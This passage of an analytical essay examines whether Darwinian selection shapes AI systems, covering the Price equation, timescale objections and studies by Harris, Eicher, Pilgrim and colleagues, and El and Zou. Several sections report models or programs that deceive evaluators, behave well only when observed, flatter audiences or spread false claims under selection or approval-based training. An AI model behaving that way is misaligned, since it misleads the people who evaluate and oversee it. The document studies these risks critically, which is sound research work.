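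Developers don't deliberately correct a trait that nobody measures. Suppose the three models also hide failed steps, again at rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and customers who see only the finished work favour them in the same proportions as before. The average rate again rises by 1.33 points, but this time no developer corrects it.

The dispute therefore depends largely on which traits developers can see and will pay to correct. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to act against signs of selfishness or deceit, a reasonable expectation when tests reveal the fault and fixing it costs little. Hendrycks's most worrying examples are faults that tests don't reveal, such as behaving well only when observed, or that are profitable, such as breaking the law when the expected fine is low.

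Developers can also push a trait in the same direction as selection. If they train their models on users' ratings, each successor might wrongly agree with users 2 percentage points more often than its parent. The average would then rise by 3.33 points, only 1.33 of them from selection.

### One trend with several explanations

A trend alone can't show whether selection or another process produced it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. Song complexity was measured by how unpredictable a song was. In the first version, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners picked their teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising turns, so they sang slightly simpler songs. In the third, singers with complex songs had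 more prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first version, had no effect in the second and favoured complexity in the third.

Biologists can usually infer selection from a lasting trend because DNA copying is accurate and mutations don't systematically improve an organism, so the transmission term is normally close to zero. Nettle argues that we can't assume the term is close to zero for culture. In some experiments, each participant hears a story or learns some words and passes them on to exactly one other person. Everyone has the same number of successors, so there is no selection, yet the material still develops regular patterns, including grammatical ones. AI development is even further from faithful copying, since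 developers change each version on purpose. Hendrycks's historical evidence consists of trends, such as the growing opacity of AI systems, that could come from selection, design or both.

Nettle suggests calling a process Darwinian only if selection produces much of the apparent design. In Lamarck's theory, organisms changed in useful directions in response to their needs, which puts the design into the transmission term. Much of AI engineering is Lamarckian in this sense. The stricter conditions in Hendrycks's appendix, which rule out "developmental bias", in effect require that transmission not push the trait in any particular direction. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary for evolution by natural selection, so an AI population that fails them may still be under selection. But we then can't predict from selection alone which way the trait will move.

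Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which doesn't mention genes, as a reason to think that Darwinian principles apply outside biology. But the equation would apply equally well to an industry in which every model left the same number of successors and engineers made all the improvements. It is so general because it is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and makes no prediction. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that the way to win a match is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know, and that the equation is similarly useful as a definition of selection.

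The equation assigns parts of a change to different causes, but it does not prove that those causes produced them. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the same algebra underlies a standard method in economics. Economists use it to divide the gap in average pay between two groups into a part due to differences in, say, education and a part due to differences in what a given education earns. Frank argues that such a split is only a description until someone specifies what would have happened if one factor had changed and the other had not. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of research on group selection, likewise warns that terms we can separate mathematically need not correspond to separate causal processes.

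In the example of the agreeable models, developers may have made their 5-point cut because the trait was spreading and customers had begun to complain. Without selection, they might have cut it by only 2 points. If so, we can't say that selection made the average 1.33 points higher than it would otherwise have been, because selection also caused part of the cut.

The split also depends on the unit of selection. Suppose that a developer starts from a model that wrongly agrees with users 20 per cent of the time, trains four candidates with rates of 17, 19, 21 and 23 per cent, and releases the last because testers liked it best. In an analysis of the market, the 3-point increase from parent to successor is all transmission. In an analysis of the laboratory, the same increase is all selection, because the four candidates average 20 per cent, the same as their parent, and the developer chose the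 one at 23.

Anyone applying the equation to real AI systems must also know which models descend from which. That is hard when a company borrows an architecture from one rival and a training method from another. Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all.

Dalla Riva shows that the equation, together with a standard model of selection and mutation, can describe lineages of language models if each model's internal representations stay fixed while it is in use and its expected success depends on its own performance, not on how common its rivals are. Dalla Riva thinks these assumptions are more plausible for small experimental models than for commercial ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation on a smaller scale, to track traits that change during a language model's later training although nobody targeted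 them.

### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal arguments, even though biology and economics are both full of formal models. Cowen said Hendrycks estimated the chance of doom at above 80 per cent, and he asked for a model that included two simple assumptions.

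At least early on, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, just as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want a ruthless agent, but most employers don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. Cowen thought that whether the market favoured ruthlessness would depend on the context, and that Hendrycks needed to explain why a decentralised market would favour it overall.

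The other assumption is that people can bind AIs with the kind of contract economists study for workers who can't be watched all the time. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the employer can in principle tie the worker's reward so closely to results that the worker has no reason to shirk. A worker who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If AIs shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them, and selection would again work in people's favour.

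The request was fair, because the customs example and Hendrycks's other cases depend on what people choose to reward, which Hendrycks doesn't model. But neither assumption guarantees a good result. The three agreeable models spread because they please people, which is also their flaw. A contract has a similar weakness, since it can tie rewards only to results that somebody can check.

Two papers from April 2026 supply formal models. They show how much of Cowen's request researchers had met three years later, though neither was written as a reply to him.

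### AIs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population of programs that design their own successors. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and the process never returns to an earlier program, so Harris represents the process as an endlessly branching tree. People decide only how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. People therefore control the selection term of the Price equation, while the AIs control the transmission term, which measures how successors differ from their parents.

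The programs will not necessarily become fitter over time. The biologist R. A. Fisher proved in 1930 that if offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises whenever members of a population differ in fitness, and rises faster the more they differ. Hendrycks uses this theorem to argue that a varied AI population will adapt faster, but Harris shows that the result no longer holds once successors can differ greatly from their parents. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs a single successor, which does slightly worse than its parent by whatever standard people use to allocate computing power. There are no alternatives to select from, so average fitness falls with every generation.

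The long-run success of a program depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first line has multiplied by 3 and the second by 512. A buyer or laboratory that looks only at current performance could easily choose the first program.

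Harris then adds a condition called "η-locking", which requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. This preserves each improvement even if the program's other descendants are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any line can reach.

This doesn't make the population safe, because fitness measures only what people reward. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators. Programs inherit the two independently, and neither interferes with the other. Fitness is highest when both are at their maximum, so η-locking drives the population towards maximum capability and maximum deception.

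Deceptive programs eventually displace equally capable honest ones, however small the reward for deception is. If capability contributes up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.1, equally capable deceivers gain on honest programs by only 1 per cent per generation. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, they would need about 460 generations to reach half. The practical importance of Harris's result therefore depends on how many generations pass before somebody changes the rewards.

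The argument also depends on deception helping the deceiver. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough to make deception harmful to them overall, the same reasoning would predict an honest population. Harris suggests that people allocate computing power by objective tests, such as a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from misleading a human judge.

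Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. Its programs can't communicate, form alliances, merge their code or adjust their designs to what people do. The results about convergence also aren't very reassuring if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, because almost all the programs could be close to the maximum fitness while a rare exception causes a catastrophe. As for Cowen's two assumptions, people can copy the AIs that please them, but Harris doesn't model how they choose. The model also has no contracts, because the programs never change their behaviour in response to a reward.

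### Tests that reward the wrong systems

The other paper, *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), assigns an explicit number to the gap between what people reward and what is good for them. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how well it does on an alignment test and another for the good or harm it does in the world. A deceptive belief passes the test but does harm. Models with better test results are more likely to be parents of the next generation, while the good or harm they do doesn't directly affect whether they reproduce.

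If the two scores are unrelated, about a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises this to 35 per cent. If the scores match perfectly, no beliefs are deceptive. Cowen's argument about pleasing people therefore depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. Stronger selection made little difference in this version because the models copied their parents exactly and the population soon ran out of variation.

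In a later version, Eicher draws the beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive groups do equally well on the test, so selection favours neither over the other and mainly removes neutral beliefs. When only 10 per cent of the beliefs drawn come from the deceptive group, 32 per cent of the final population is deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling.

The rise is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 10 per cent includes only beliefs drawn from the deceptive group, while the 32 per cent includes every harmful belief that passes the test, including some from the neutral group. If the other 90 per cent were half neutral and half benign, removing all the neutral beliefs would raise the deceptive group's share only to 18 per cent.

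Eicher also adds mutation, in which a model may swap some inherited beliefs for random ones. Under the strongest selection, this raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, while the models' average value to the world stayed slightly negative.

Eicher then tries several remedies. When evaluators gradually got better at recognising harmful beliefs, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Used alone, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' real value. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value, while test scores hardly changed. Eicher attributes this to synergy but didn't test the measures in pairs. Mutation alone had raised test scores by 0.15 and better evaluators alone had lowered them by 0.10, so the steady scores may largely be the sum of these separate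 effects.

Eicher's simulation assumes identical evaluators and beliefs that act independently of one another. A model never loses customers because of a harmful belief, and no developer removes a belief because it is harmful. The only deliberate improvement is to the evaluation. In the example of the three agreeable models, the simulation would include the 1.33 points of selection but not the developers' 5-point cut. Harris's model includes plenty of redesign, but the AIs do it. The two papers therefore only partly meet Cowen's request. Both make copying depend on human approval, but neither includes contracts, or a developer who can see a fault in a successor and decide whether fixing it is worth the money.

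### The statistics of changes to AI architectures

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, April 2026) uses published data instead of a model. It collects 935 "ablation" experiments from 161 publications, in which researchers removed or altered one part of an AI system and measured the effect on performance. Spiro compares these changes to biological mutations and argues that AI and biological evolution follow the same statistical laws.

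Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68 per cent made performance worse, 19 per cent made little difference and 13 per cent improved it. Most effects were small, but extreme effects, especially harmful ones, were more common than in a bell curve. Studies of mutations in viruses, yeast, fruit flies and other organisms have found broadly similar patterns, although only 1 to 6 per cent of those mutations were beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher share of improvements in AI to engineers' foresight.

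The similarity is less exact than it sounds. Individual measurements were available for only two of the eight biological cases, so Spiro generated most of the biological curves from published summaries. Which organism is the closest match also depends on how similarity is measured. Spiro describes a value of 0.65 for the spread of harmful effects as within the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range.

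The figure of 13 per cent is also a poor measure of foresight. Researchers usually remove a component to show that it was useful. If performance improves, the engineers who added the component had made the system worse. The figure depends on how Spiro gathered the data. Across all types of ablation, none of the 140 experiments collected by hand improved performance, but 15 per cent of the 795 extracted by a language model did.

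Spiro concludes that the pattern comes from the "fitness landscape", meaning how performance varies across possible designs, and not from how anyone searches it. If so, blind mutation and deliberate engineering would produce the same curve, and even a perfect match wouldn't show which of them is at work. Spiro also concedes that the pattern might appear in any complex system made of parts. Programmers find a similar distribution of effects when they deliberately introduce small errors into ordinary software to check their tests.

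Spiro responds that the case rests on several resemblances taken together. The number of named AI architectures rose along an S-shaped curve, with bursts of new designs in 2017 and 2021, much as new species appear in bursts in the fossil record. Different research groups also independently invented each of 14 features, such as the attention mechanism in modern language models, at least three times, as different animals independently evolved eyes. But fashions and markets can also produce bursts followed by saturation, and researchers read each other's papers, which Spiro accepts may inflate the count of independent inventions.

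The ablation data show how performance changes when someone removes part of a system. They contain neither term in the Price equation, because nobody normally releases the damaged system or builds successors from it. To separate selection from design, Spiro would need to know which systems other researchers copied and how they changed the copies.

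## Whether selection is fast enough to matter

Even if selection favours a harmful trait in AI systems, developers may redesign the systems before the trait becomes common. This timescale objection is compatible with more of Hendrycks's position than the domestication argument is, because it can hold even if selection is blind. It depends only on how much selection can change the systems before somebody intervenes.

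### An early version of the objection

Perry Metzger predicted that Darwinian evolution would continue indefinitely, because competitors that have limited resources and can pass on their characteristics always face selection. Yudkowsky (2007) replied in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that Metzger's argument leaves out how much selection they face.

Companies, the main example, resemble evolving organisms in that they compete, occasionally spin off new companies and sometimes die. They pass on their traits less reliably, because much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage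 has time to spread over 768 generations, and a second gene that depends on the first can then spread too.

Selection removes incompetent companies, but Yudkowsky argues that it contributes little to their complex features. He compares it to the way we are less likely to see stars that exploded young. Stars don't pass their longevity on to other stars, so nobody expects future stars to contain machinery for burning longer. People design the complex features of companies, and those designs contain perhaps a thousand bits (yes-or-no answers) of information, while bankruptcy adds only a handful.

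The point about blurred inheritance applies to AI only in some cases. A redesigned model may resemble its predecessor as loosely as a spin-off resembles its parent company, but copying a prompt or a file of weights reproduces it exactly.

### Generations and years

Hendrycks answers that what matters is the number of generations rather than years. Animals usually need centuries or millennia to change noticeably, but an AI could copy and edit its own code so quickly that several generations could pass in minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement, Luc Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". The announcement adds that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

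A billion generations in 80 years would mean one every two and a half seconds. Prompts could change that fast, but nobody trains a large model in that time. Whether selection is fast enough to matter therefore depends on whether the unit of selection is the prompt or the model.

Let $p$ be a variant's share of the population, and suppose it leaves $w$ successors for every one that a rival leaves. The variant's odds are its share divided by everyone else's, $p/(1-p)$, and each generation multiplies them by $w$. After $t$ generations,

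$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = w^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}{\ln w}$$

The number of generations a variant takes to spread is the change in the natural logarithm of its odds divided by $\ln w$, where $w$ is its relative fitness. Growing from 1 to 99 per cent of the population multiplies the odds by 9,801, which has a natural logarithm of 9.19. This takes about 96 generations with a 10 per cent fitness advantage ($\ln w = 0.095$) and about 13 with a twofold advantage ($\ln w = 0.69$).

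| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | Two major releases a year | Daily replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 462 years | 2.5 years |
| 3% | 311 | 155 years | 10 months |
| 10% | 96 | 48 years | 14 weeks |
| 100% (twofold) | 13 | 7 years | 2 weeks |

Yudkowsky's figure of 768 generations is higher than the 311 in the table because it starts from a single copy of a new mutation. In a population of 100,000, the formula gives about 780 generations for a mutation to go from one copy to all but one. A single copy can also disappear by chance, and a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading. A company that ships a new trait to 10,000 customers at once avoids the slow start and most of the risk of losing the trait by chance.

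The objection looks strong for major models, since few engineers would expect a design from 2026 to have recognisable descendants after 96 releases. It looks weak for prompts and agents, because a company might take about 14 weeks just to review its settings.

### What a generation has to contain

The column for daily replacement assumes that the variant gains its full advantage every day. If it instead gains 10 per cent on its rivals every six months, that is about 0.05 per cent a day, and the spread from 1 to 99 per cent still takes 48 years with daily replacement. Shorter generations speed up selection only if each one includes a new test of which variant does better.

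Fast turnover can favour traits that pay early, even if they lose money in the end, because some test results arrive late. In the customs example, raising the fine to £30,000 made each false declaration lose £1,000 on average. But the extra £2,000 comes in at once, while the fine may arrive a year later. A company that compares agents weekly would see the loose one earning £140,000 a year and the strict one £100,000, and would copy the loose one.

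Even if systems can be copied quickly, the population may still be replaced slowly. Yudkowsky counts generations by how much of the population is new. If customers replace 1 per cent of their assistants each day, one generation takes about 100 days, however fast the assistants can be copied. Once the hardware is full, selection can continue only if people keep switching off old systems to make room.

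Hendrycks argues that rapid development doesn't undermine inheritance, because each version still resembles the one before it. That satisfies the Lewontin conditions, but it isn't enough for a particular trait to spread. Suppose a rare variant leaves 110 successors for every 100 that its rivals leave, and redesign removes the trait from a tenth of them. Only 99 successors keep the trait, so it becomes rarer despite its advantage. A trait with a 10 per cent advantage can spread only if redesign removes it from less than about 9 per cent of successors in each generation. For a trait with a twofold advantage, the limit is half.

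The losses could be much larger than that if successors differ from their parents as much as Harris, and Boudry and Friederich, expect. Whether a trait survives redesign can then matter more than how useful it is. A trait with a 50 per cent advantage declines if redesign removes it from 40 per cent of successors, while a trait with a 10 per cent advantage still spreads if redesign removes it from only 2 per cent. A habit that models pick up from training data that all developers use might survive redesign this often.

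Harris describes a biological version of this effect, "survival of the flattest". Organisms with a very fit but fragile design can lose to less fit ones whose mutated offspring still do reasonably well, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this. Harris doesn't apply this model to AI, because it assumes mutations are as likely in one direction as in the other, while AI redesign has a direction.

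Developers can also respond before a trait takes over. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage needs 25 generations to go from 1 to 10 per cent of the population, which takes more than twelve years at two releases a year but only 25 days with daily replacement. At the daily rate, a company that reviews its agents every three months could find the trait in 98 per cent of them. Developers' habit of redesigning within months therefore protects well against slow changes in major models but poorly against fast changes in prompts, and in either case it works only if somebody is looking for the trait.

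Finally, the advantage has to last. A variant that starts at 1 per cent and keeps a 10 per cent advantage for only 20 generations reaches about 6 per cent. If customers' tastes then reverse for another 20 generations, it falls back to 1 per cent.

### Sorting and building

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post points out that selection can matter without producing anything complex. Suppose engineers build tiny machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a single copying error disables that circuit in one machine, it and its descendants will keep multiplying after the others stop. This takes one step of selection and creates no new ability, but it could be disastrous.

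The comment is consistent with the post, whose requirements, such as accurate inheritance through many generations, apply to building complex adaptations. Sorting existing variants requires much less. The spread of the loose customs agent and the loss of Alder's confirmation step are both examples of sorting. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, traits shifted after about two and a half turnovers of the population.

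Building a trait takes longer because each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose a lasting drive for self-preservation required ten changes, each with a 10 per cent advantage, and each useful only after the previous one had become common. That would take about 960 generations, which is 480 years at the pace of major releases, or 2.6 years with daily replacement. These figures leave out the wait for each change to appear. They also assume nobody redesigns the system in the meantime and selection keeps pushing in the same direction.

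Selection may not need to create the drive. If a developer writes it into a system, or a model acquires it through the mimicry that Drexler describes, selection only has to favor systems that have it. Picking one variant out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, which is far too little to design a complex drive but enough to choose a system that already has one. This preserves part of Hendrycks's prediction about which systems will become common, but it abandons the idea that selection creates their worst traits, as it created the instincts of lions.

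### A model of people and AI evolving together

The economist Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, both at MIT, model the speed of selection more formally in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They divide AI systems into lineages that inherit different tendencies to help people. Helping uses up some of the resources a system could use to multiply. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, hits a whole lineage, and its systems must then be restored to survive.

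If people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, helping works as insurance against shocks. Suppose a shock occurs in 5 per cent of generations, helping uses 10 per cent of a system's resources, and people restore only the helpful systems afterwards. The fastest-growing lineage then helps half the time. Selection can therefore favour some helpfulness even if no AI intends to cooperate.

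Lo and Zhao define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. That gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. They prove that if the fastest-growing type starts out rarer than another, the average time it takes to catch up is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its advantage in growth rate. This is essentially the log-odds formula extended to include random shocks.

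They also simulated what happens when people stop penalising unhelpful systems. In three cases, the median time for the population to come close to its long-run behaviour was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or about 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. During the first 25 years or so, the systems still helped at least 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 to 48 per cent in the long run.

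Selection can be much faster under other assumptions. If helping lowers a system's fitness by 5 per cent and people no longer favour helpful systems in any way, a group split evenly between fully helpful and fully unhelpful systems will be only about 7 per cent helpful after 50 AI generations. Selection is fastest during a shock. If people restore only helpful systems, a lineage that never helps and can't restore itself disappears in the first shock, within a single generation.

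When Lo and Zhao study how the two populations evolve together, they generally assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever grows fastest. They call this an approximation and acknowledge that real adjustment could take several human generations if the favoured type is rare or has only a small advantage. Their analysis of human survival relies heavily on this assumption. In their own simulations, however, the adjustment could take centuries, and people would be unlikely to leave AI development alone for that long. The model also has no engineers who redesign systems, and selection can't produce a type that is missing from the population. Lo and Zhao present the model's thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

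But slow selection isn't necessarily reassuring. In one of the three simulated cases, the systems eventually help only 20 per cent of the time, below the one third that the example requires for human survival. Someone who observed them for the first 25 years would see mostly helpful behaviour and could conclude that the problem was solved.

A second paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares selection with faster ways of adapting. In its model, the environment changes suddenly and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99 per cent of the resulting loss in growth. This falls to 22 generations if individuals can also learn and pass on what they have learned, and to about six if they also try out one variant of themselves in each generation.

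Learning is faster than selection here because learners can improve at once, while selection has little effect until the rare type spreads. As learners improve, the differences between lineages shrink, which weakens selection. This result assumes that learning removes a tenth of the remaining error in each generation. If it removed less than about 8 per cent, selection would be faster in the long run.

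This turns the objection into the claim that learning and redesign overtake selection before it can do much. That is good news only if they lead to the right behaviour. When Lo and Zhao give the learners a faulty test, more searching leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection can eventually correct the population, but only because some individuals still behave correctly, and the correction is slowest when the error is small. Correct behaviour in the model also means whatever helps a lineage grow, which may not be what people want.

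### Which versions of the objection survive

The timescale objection succeeds against the idea that selection will gradually build animal-like drives into major AI models. Even ten small steps would take centuries at two releases a year, and engineers would replace the designs long before then. Hendrycks's point about fast generations doesn't rebut this objection, because the units that are replaced daily are mostly prompts and agents, which get their complex abilities from the underlying model.

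Sorting among major models is a closer case. Birch's market share rose quickly, from 53 to 76 per cent in nine years, because its assistant started with about half the customers. From a share of 1 per cent, the same advantage would have taken 39 years to reach half. The objection is therefore weak when a harmful trait is already common or has a very large advantage, and strong when the trait is rare and only slightly useful.

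The objection that selection is too slow to matter fails for prompts, agents and modified copies of models if the results of each version come in quickly, the trait survives copying, and nobody is checking for it. A company could find out whether the first two conditions hold for its own systems, and could start checking for the trait.

Müller and colleagues ask for "restrained confidence" in any claim about timing, because AI development lacks transparency and could accelerate itself. That caution applies to both the objection and their own warnings. If AI research shortened the gap between major releases from six months to one month, the 48 years in the table would become eight.

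## Evidence that selection produces traits nobody chose

The best evidence that selection can give prompts and agents a trait nobody wanted comes from a market experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026. Selection can also act on prompts and agents quickly, but its speed doesn't show that it has ever produced such a trait.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues set up small markets in which 20 AI agents answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

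In one version of the market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was given the payment rule, and the agents had no feedback or memory.

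The researchers ran two versions of the market ten times each, one that charged agents for errors and one that charged them for tokens. At the start, agents wrote about 310 tokens per answer and got 37 per cent of answers right. Under either rule, the average agent was losing a little over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth. Where errors cost money, average accuracy rose to 94 per cent by the last round and answers grew to 443 tokens. Where tokens cost money, answers shrank to 160 tokens and accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the rules of that market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy.

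The final prompts show how this happened. Those in the market with fines included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The model is much better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, but a prompt that forbids this reduces token charges. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so more rounds would probably have favoured even shorter answers.

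### The neutral condition

The rewriting could have changed the agents even without the market. A language model that rewrites a prompt 50 times may keep adding phrases about care and rigour because such phrases are common in prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a third version with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of agents that it also picked at random. Prompts still varied and new agents still inherited them, but success no longer affected which ones spread.

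In this neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent and answers grew from 310 to 383 tokens. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But with only ten runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the rewriting had no effect, and the researchers accept that the rewriting may have pushed prompts towards eliciting longer, more careful answers.

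The possible bias matters more for the result where errors cost money. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points there, but it also rose by 29 in the neutral runs, which had no selection, so selection may account for only about half of the improvement. Where tokens cost money, selection had to work against the bias. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, but it reached 67 per cent in the neutral runs, so the effect of selection was larger than the fall alone suggests. In the terms of the Price equation, transmission probably raised accuracy while selection lowered it.

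Three of the four changes in the two markets differed significantly from the neutral runs. The exception was the increase in token use in the market where errors cost money (443 tokens against 383), which the rewriting could have caused.

The prompts' family trees are also consistent with selection. In the neutral runs, about seven of the 20 original agents still had descendants at the end. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Anything in that founder's prompt could then spread, whether or not it saved tokens.

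### Correlated traits

Biologists call accuracy and token use correlated traits here, because a change in one tends to bring a change in the other. Suppose that selection acts only on a trait $x$, and that both $x$ and a second trait $y$ pass faithfully to the next generation. In the simplest case, the expected change in $y$ is

$$\Delta y = b\,\Delta x, \quad \text{where} \quad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

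Here $b$ is the slope of the line that best predicts $y$ from $x$ across the population. If agents that write 10 fewer tokens tend to be 2 percentage points less accurate, selection that shortens answers by 150 tokens should also lower accuracy by about 30 points. In the token market, answers became 149 tokens shorter and accuracy fell by 27 points.

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection didn't create the link between the two traits. The way the language model does arithmetic links them, so selecting for one also changed the other.

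The token market differs from the customs example, where somebody wrote the loose instruction and somebody profited from it. No one in the token market wrote an instruction to be wrong, and no agent earned anything by being wrong, yet the final population was wrong nine times out of ten. Selection can therefore make a harmful trait common through its correlation with other traits, even if nobody wants it and it brings no advantage itself.

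But a correlation like this depends on the agents' design, so redesigning them can break it as well as remove the trait. If engineers gave the agents a calculator, for example, they could be both brief and accurate, and charging for tokens would no longer reduce accuracy. Anyone using correlated traits to predict the behaviour of future AI systems would have to remeasure the correlations for each new model.

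Pilgrim and colleagues expect many other correlated traits and mention two findings from training. Models trained to write insecure code have become harmful in unrelated ways, and models trained for human approval have become more flattering and less accurate. Training linked the traits in both cases, but selection among finished models could act on them afterwards.

### Selection or a bad measure of success

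A rival explanation is that somebody optimised a poor measure of success and ignored the side effects, a familiar problem in machine learning. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that once tracked what people want may stop tracking it when they optimise for it. The buyers in the token market presumably wanted correct answers at a low price, but they paid the same for any answer and charged only for length.

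Pilgrim and colleagues reply that they gave the agents no goal to exploit. The agents didn't know what the market rewarded and weren't trying to earn money. Accuracy collapsed because of which agents went bankrupt and whose prompts the program copied.

The two explanations are compatible because they explain different things about the change. The faulty payment rule explains its direction, which a buyer who knew how the model does arithmetic could have predicted from the prices alone. Selection explains how the change happened without anyone responding to those prices. When the same agents were rewritten in the same way but replaced at random, accuracy did not fall. The agents resemble Alchian's travellers, who survive because they happen to be on the road with petrol stations.

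The experiment shows what can happen in a market, but not whether it happens in existing ones. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. They picked a task in which accuracy was known to depend on length, and used a pilot study to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. They tested only one language model, and the agents didn't trade or communicate. People also wrote the rule that determined which prompts spread, so a critic could call this unusually careless breeding.

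No buyer ever looked at an answer, which is the most artificial feature of the setup. A real arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten would soon have no customers. But occasional checks might not protect accuracy. Suppose a market charged for tokens and also imposed the 500-unit fine for each error that a buyer caught. A careful agent with 443 tokens and 94 per cent accuracy would pay 283 units more per round for tokens than a terse one with 160 tokens and 10 per cent accuracy. If buyers checked every answer, the careful agent would save 420 units in fines. It would therefore do better only if buyers checked more than about two thirds of the answers.

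The experiment is most relevant to work that is harder to check than arithmetic, such as summarizing a thousand legal documents. Buyers of such work see the price of every answer but rarely learn whether it was right.

### Training on what an audience prefers

Several other studies report that competition makes AI systems behave worse, but competition can affect a system without any selection among systems. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. For each task, a model wrote two versions of a message, and twenty simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. The simpler of two training methods trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

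The trained models became somewhat more persuasive and usually less honest. One sales pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. El and Zou found that harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

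Their most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of one model's posts. The other model's posts also became more popular under the same training, but disinformation in them fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. Some of the headline comparisons combine different experiments. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

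This study had no population of models. Each model's successor was the same model after further training, and no model spread at another's expense. The audience did select among messages, and training made messages like the winners more common. But at the level of models, the change was entirely a transmission change. The researchers optimised for approval, which didn't depend on truth, and this poor measure of success explains the change without appeal to evolution.

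Even this explanation may not cover every result. One of the models misrepresented products more often after training (1.4 per cent of pitches instead of 0.9) while its success in sales hardly changed, so the false claims don't seem to have won it customers. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones. A neutral condition, with a model trained on messages picked at random, would have shown how much of the dishonesty came from the audience's preferences and how much from extra training of any kind.

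### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

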